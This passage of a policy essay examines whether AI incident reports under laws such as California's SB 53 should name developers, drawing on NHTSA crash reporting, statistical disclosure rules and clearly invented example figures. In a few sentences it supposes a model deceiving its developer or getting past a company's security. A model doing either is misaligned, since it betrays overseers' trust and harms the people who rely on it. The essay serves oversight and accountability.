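| EU AI Act and code | Providers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Incident, company or model | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where necessary | Nothing required | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
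| NHTSA's standing order | Vehicle makers and operators, to NHTSA | Crash | Each reported crash, with some details confidential | Nothing; readers can add up the rows | About $28,000 per violation per day, up to about $139 million |

NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report a crash involving driver assistance if the only reason to report it was that a vehicle needed towing. For automated vehicles, they must report a minor crash only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. A fall in reports after that date would therefore not show that the roads had become safer.

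A company can also ask NHTSA to keep parts of a report confidential, including the software version and the written account of the crash. Tesla did this for the accounts of its first robotaxi crashes in 2025, while Waymo, its main competitor, generally left its accounts public. Readers could see which city a Tesla had crashed in and how badly, but they couldn't judge whether the software was at fault or another driver had hit the Tesla while it was stationary.

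Companies also control what goes into their reports. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Someone has to check that companies' reports are complete, because publishing them by company does not ensure it.

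#### Why the counts don't rank companies

NHTSA's first data release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance over about ten months. Tesla accounted for 273 of them, Honda for 90 and Subaru for 10. The figures don't show that Tesla's system was the most dangerous, because the order doesn't require companies to report how many miles people drove with the systems switched on. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company automatically, while some competitors learn of a crash only if the owner complains.

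Two invented robotaxi companies show how much the mileage matters.

| Company | Reported crashes | Miles driven | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 40 | 80 million | 0.5 |
| L | 8 | 4 million | 2.0 |

K looks five times as dangerous as L by count alone, but L's rate per mile is four times K's. Even that rate could mislead if L drove mostly in crowded city centres and K mostly on motorways.

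Incident counts for AI developers would have the same defect. A company whose agents work ten million hours a year will probably have more incidents than one whose agents work 100,000, and SB 53 doesn't require either to report those hours. A company that watches its agents closely will also discover more incidents. As with airlines' reports of near misses, publishing incident counts by company without other data could therefore make the most careful company look worst.

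That is as much an argument for adding the missing denominator and an account of each incident as it is for withholding the names. Critical safety incidents should also be rare enough that people can learn from them without a rate. If a model has deceived its developer, a hospital that relies on it will mainly want to know what the model did and whether the company has fixed the problem. NHTSA publishes the names with a warning about how to read the numbers.

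### Should the states publish the names?

California's legislators wrote in the law that they kept incident reports secret because publishing them could endanger people or hamper the response to an incident. For example, if a model had found a way past a company's security, a detailed report could help someone else use the same method before the company fixed the flaw.

The danger depends on what the report reveals and when. It justifies withholding the technical details, and perhaps the whole report for some months. It is a weak reason to withhold the company's name permanently, after the company has repaired the flaw or withdrawn the model. The Federal Reserve also fears the effects of naming its emergency borrowers, but must name them after about two years. SB 53 sets no similar deadline for naming companies.

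Elsewhere in SB 53's findings, legislators declared that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust, and that the public needs "timely and accurate information". Anonymous incident data do little for competition, because customers can't tell from a combined total which of two companies is safer.

The trade groups that fought these bills mostly objected to the work involved. Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) quoted Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, who complained of "vague disclosure and reporting mandates" that would add to companies' burdens. That objection concerns whether companies should have to write reports at all. Once a company has written one, releasing a version that names it would take little work beyond some redaction.

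Fear of publicity is a more serious objection, and it goes beyond the argument that anonymity encourages candour in aviation reports. A pilot's near miss may leave a trace on radar, and a car crash usually has witnesses, but an incident on a company's own computers may be known only to a few employees, who can decide to keep quiet.

Suppose a report that names the company would cost it $20 million in lost sales, and the state discovers one in ten concealed incidents. If caught, the company loses the same sales and pays a $1 million penalty, for a total of $21 million. Concealment therefore costs $2.1 million on average, compared with $20 million for reporting. The penalty would have to be $180 million to make the two equal. The example leaves out moral reasons to report and any extra damage from a cover-up, but it suggests that naming companies could reduce reporting if penalties stay as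 low as they are. An EU fine of 3% of revenue could reach $180 million for a company with revenue of about $6 billion. Protecting employees who speak up also helps, because it makes discovery more likely.

Some researchers would share the details with a limited audience first. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers disclose safety-critical information to government and to one another, and that independent experts in universities and civil society receive the key parts. Other developers could then check their own models for the same fault, and the experts could challenge a regulator that did too little. The state laws don't give other developers or these experts a right to see the reports. Sharing the details this way would do more to prevent another incident than publishing only a total, but customers would still have to choose a model without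 them.

Supporters of the current laws see them as a way to gather evidence for better ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned, called the approach "trust but verify". Scott Singer and colleagues reused the phrase in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November. They argue that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, gives government bodies the means to check the companies' claims, and can use what it learns to write later policies. They also warn that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The group is well informed but has a stake in the subject, as contributors have since moved to Cal OES, Anthropic and OpenAI.

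If only officials can verify what companies report, the public has to trust those officials. At Bristol and in the savings and loan crisis, the people who had figures for each institution failed to act on them, and outsiders had too little information to press them to act. If Cal OES receives three reports about one company in a year and does nothing, a legislator who reads an anonymised count of three will have no particular reason to ask about that company. The Legislature could ask for the reports themselves, but SB 53 only allows Cal OES to send them and doesn't require it to.

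Publishing a short account under the company's name after a fixed delay would answer most of these objections. The delay would give the company time to repair the flaw, and officials could withhold details that might help an attacker. Companies would still have an incentive to conceal problems, so penalties would also need to be higher. New York's office could introduce the delayed accounts by rule, but only the legislature can raise the penalties.

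*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, examines the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would displace state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. According to the post, this displacement does not depend on the bill's new federal duties, so the state rules would stay displaced if a court struck down the federal transparency rules. Companies could then stop publishing even the frameworks and transparency reports they now issue under their own names.

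## Can figures about a handful of companies be anonymised without hiding a failure?

California's law requires an anonymised report on AI incidents but doesn't explain how to anonymise figures about so few companies. National statistical agencies have long had the same problem with business data. They collect figures such as turnover in confidence, then publish totals for each industry and region. If a region has only one mining company, the published total for mining there is that company's turnover, and its rivals can see it.

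US law bans the Census Bureau from publishing anything from which readers could identify a particular establishment's data, as Sullivan (1992) notes in *An Overview of Disclosure Principles*. Agencies also have a practical reason for caution, because a company that expects a rival to see its figures may refuse to answer the next survey or, if the survey is compulsory, give false answers.

### Three rules for protecting firms

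*Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a manual for European statistical agencies, defines the three most common rules for deciding whether a total is safe to publish. *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data* (Linehan and Dineen) lists the same three for Ireland's statistics office.

| Rule | The agency withholds a total if |
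|---|---|
| Minimum frequency | Fewer than a set number of firms contribute to it, usually three |
| Dominance | The *n* largest contributions exceed *k*% of it |
| p-percent | The total minus the two largest contributions is less than *p*% of the largest |

The minimum is usually three firms because, with only two, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's exactly. The other two rules also guard against close estimates.

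The second largest contributor to a total is the firm best placed to estimate the largest contribution. It can subtract its own figure from the total, which gives an estimate that is too high by the combined contributions of the remaining firms. The p-percent rule requires that error to be at least *p*% of the largest contribution.

A dominance rule based only on the largest firm's share can miss this danger. In an example from the handbook, the two largest firms contribute 50,000 and 49,000 to a total of 100,000. The largest firm's share is 50%, far below a limit of 90%, but the second firm can estimate its rival's figure at 51,000, only 2% too high.

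### Two years of incidents at five developers

None of the AI incident laws cited in the previous section prescribes these rules, but a hypothetical example illustrates what would happen if officials adopted them. Five developers report incidents to a state over two years, and the state applies the p-percent rule with *p* = 20.

| Developer | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| F | 12 | 12 |
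| G | 3 | 5 |
| H | 2 | 1 |
| J | 1 | 0 |
| M | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 18 |
| Total minus the two largest | 3 | 1 |
| That remainder as a share of the largest | 25% | 8.3% |
| May the state publish the total? | Yes | No |

In the first year, G can work out that F had at most 15 incidents, which is 25% above the true figure. In the second year, G can work out that F had at most 13, which is only one above the true figure, so the state must withhold the total. A dominance rule with a limit of 85% for the two largest developers would give the same results, since F and G account for 83% of the incidents in the first year and 94% in the second.

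F's record is equally bad in both years. The state publishes the total when other developers have enough incidents to obscure F's figure, and withholds it when F and G have nearly all of them. If all 18 incidents had happened at F, the state would have to withhold the total under any value of *p*. The rule therefore requires the state to withhold the total when failures are most concentrated. That makes sense for turnover, which a firm may reasonably want to keep from rivals, but customers need to know when safety failures are concentrated at one firm.

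Serious AI incidents should also be rare, which makes the problem worse. A total above zero can pass the p-percent rule only if at least three developers had an incident. If only one developer had incidents, the published figure would be blank whether it had one or 100.

A published total also doesn't mean that the failures are spread out. If one developer had 15 incidents and the other four had one each, the remainder after subtracting the two largest counts would be 3, exactly 20% of 15. So the state could publish the total of 19, even though 79% of the incidents happened at one company.

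Readers can't easily check the state's decision either, because Hundepool and colleagues insist that agencies keep *p* secret. In the first year, knowing *p* could have helped G estimate F's figure. If G knew that *p* was 20 and that only F had more incidents, it could infer that the 15 incidents at developers other than G were at least 1.2 times F's figure. G would then know that F had at most 12, which is the true number.

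#### Who can lift the protection?

An agency can publish an unsafe total if the firms at risk sign waivers. The handbook then applies the p-percent rule only to protect the firms that haven't signed one. In the second year, a waiver from F would leave G as the largest developer to protect. The remainder of 1 is 20% of G's 5 incidents, so the state could publish the total. A waiver from G alone would not be enough, because F would still need protection. F, the developer with the most failures, could therefore decide whether the public saw even the total.

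European foreign trade statistics protect firms only on request, rather than by default. According to the handbook, the ordinary rules would blank out a very large share of the detailed trade tables, and for a long time few firms complained seriously about this exception. AI incident figures have the same problem with blanks, but a developer with a bad record would almost certainly request protection.

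### Identification by subtraction

Even a total that passes the rules may not stay anonymous, because companies can publish their own figures. In the first year M has good reason to announce that it had no incidents. Suppose H and J then publish their counts of 2 and 1. The public can work out that F and G had 15 between them, and G can subtract its own 3 to find F's exact number. If G publishes its count as well, anyone can do the sum:

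18 − (3 + 2 + 1 + 0) = 12

The state can't prevent this by checking the total more carefully, since the companies may publish months later. Hundepool and colleagues describe a total for 100 firms, 99 of which are listed on the stock market and must publish their figures, so anyone could calculate the last firm's figure. They question whether an agency should therefore treat every total with fewer than 101 contributors as unsafe, and point out that it usually can't know how many figures outsiders could combine. With five AI developers, outsiders need only four figures to calculate the fifth, and some companies have already published accounts of their incidents.

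This partly benefits the public. If the state publishes a total and all but one developer disclose their counts, anyone can work out the remaining count by subtraction. A developer therefore can't hide by staying silent, whereas a weak insurer could in the European stress test of 2018.

But the calculation is correct only if everyone counts incidents the same way. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsettled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Suppose G's three incidents were the same fault on three different days, and G publishes a count of one while the state counts three. A journalist would then calculate that F had 14 incidents, and F would be blamed for two of G's. F could correct the mistake only by giving up its anonymity.

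#### Subtracting one total from another

Readers can also uncover a withheld figure by subtraction when the state breaks incidents down by type. Suppose the 18 incidents in the first year were 12 break-ins, spread across four developers, and six cases of deception, all at F. The deception figure fails the p-percent rule, so the state withholds it. But if the state publishes the total and the break-in figure, which passes the rule, readers can subtract 12 from 18 to get the six. The state must therefore withhold a second figure to protect the first, which statisticians call secondary suppression.

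The handbook gives a similar example with industrial production. A sector's total is €56,600 million, and two of its three subsectors produce €47,600 million and €8,002 million. Withholding the third figure does not hide it, because readers can subtract the other two from the total to get €998 million.

Broader categories reduce the problem but tell readers less. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents involving AI agents, recommends categories broad enough that each contains enough reports. This does not protect a company whose reports make up the whole category, as with the six cases of deception. The number of companies in each category matters more than the number of reports, and subsidiaries of one group should count as one company, as in the handbook's method for business statistics.

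The paper also recommends avoiding narrative text in standardised reports. A description can identify a company. If only one of the five developers lets people download its models, for example, an account of an incident with a downloadable model identifies that developer. But other developers may need the description to find the same fault in their own systems.

### What is the anonymity for?

Early arguments for anonymous AI incident reports were about voluntary sharing. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) observed that when a company shares an incident, its reputation suffers while everyone benefits from the information. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) therefore suggested anonymous disclosure to a trusted third party as one way to encourage sharing until regulators required it. The argument is weaker where companies are legally required to report, though small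 fines may not be enough to make them comply.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries. They distinguish between two goals, helping an industry learn and holding companies responsible, and find that few systems do both well because the goals often call for opposite designs. For instance, fear of a fine may discourage voluntary reports, but anonymous reports are hard to investigate. Most of the mandatory systems they reviewed identify the company, at least to the body that receives the report.

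Confidentiality also doesn't guarantee that companies will take part. The US railway regulator copied NASA's aviation reporting system, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be as cooperative as airlines, partly because competition already makes them reluctant to share technical information.

Other public reporting systems suggest that secrecy need not be the default. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, compares 11 of them, most run by US government agencies, and lists at least seven as open to the public, including those for harm from drugs and medical devices. Two aviation systems for near misses are more restrictive, with one releasing anonymised reports and the other only aggregate summaries. A similar division for AI would withhold companies' names in reports on near misses and publish them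 in reports on serious harm.

### Remedies for a small sector

The table applies four possible remedies to the second year, when F had 12 incidents, G had 5 and H had 1. The wording of the results is invented.

| Remedy | What the public might read | Main cost | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named reports to the regulator, with public distribution measures | "Three of five developers had incidents, and one had more than ten" | Customers still can't tell which | Bank regulators |
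| Delayed naming | The same, then each company's incidents a year later | Customers choose without the names in the meantime | The Federal Reserve, for emergency loans |
| Naming only above a threshold | "F and G each had at least five incidents" | Companies have a reason to stay just below it | California, for data breaches |
| A published auditor's opinion on each company | "F did not follow its own safety plan" | Audit fees, and reliance on the auditor's judgement | Illinois, for AI safety plans from 2028 |

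#### Publishing the spread

Distribution measures take little extra work to produce, since the regulator already has the reports, but they don't fully protect anonymity in a sector of five companies. Publishing the exact maximum would reveal F's count, and even a range could identify F once the other companies had published their counts. A regulator that wants to publish such measures must accept a greater risk of identification than a statistical agency would.

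Hundepool and colleagues describe a method that replaces withheld figures with the ranges that readers could calculate anyway. No agency had adopted it when they wrote, partly because most users seem to prefer exact figures. But someone choosing between AI developers might well prefer a range to no figure at all.

#### Waiting before naming

Delayed naming solves the subtraction problem because the state eventually publishes the names, so nobody has to deduce them. The length of the delay matters more for AI than for bank loans. If the state waits two years, as the Federal Reserve does for its discount window, the developer may have replaced the model long before customers learn about the incident. For AI, it would be better to name the developer once it has fixed the fault, or after a set maximum delay if it hasn't.

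#### Setting a threshold

California's data breach law shows how a threshold for naming companies can work. If a breach affects more than 500 residents, the business must send the attorney general a copy of the notice it gives them, and the attorney general publishes it under the business's name. The number of people affected is a better threshold than the number of incidents, because counting incidents could penalise the company that looks hardest for problems.

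The definition still needs care. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari on state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data. Companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key, which made the encryption useless. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. The injury requirements in California's AI law may similarly exclude break-ins that hurt nobody.

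#### Relying on an auditor

An auditor's opinion works well in a sector of five companies. It contains no incident count, so rivals can't work out each other's figures by subtraction, and every company gets one whether its record is good or bad. But the public learns only about what the auditor has to examine, and Illinois doesn't require audits to check whether a company reported every incident.

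A state could close that gap by requiring the auditor to also give an opinion on whether the company reported all the incidents it knew of and whether it fixed their causes. A customer who read that F had failed on either count would know which company to ask, even if the state had withheld the total of 18.
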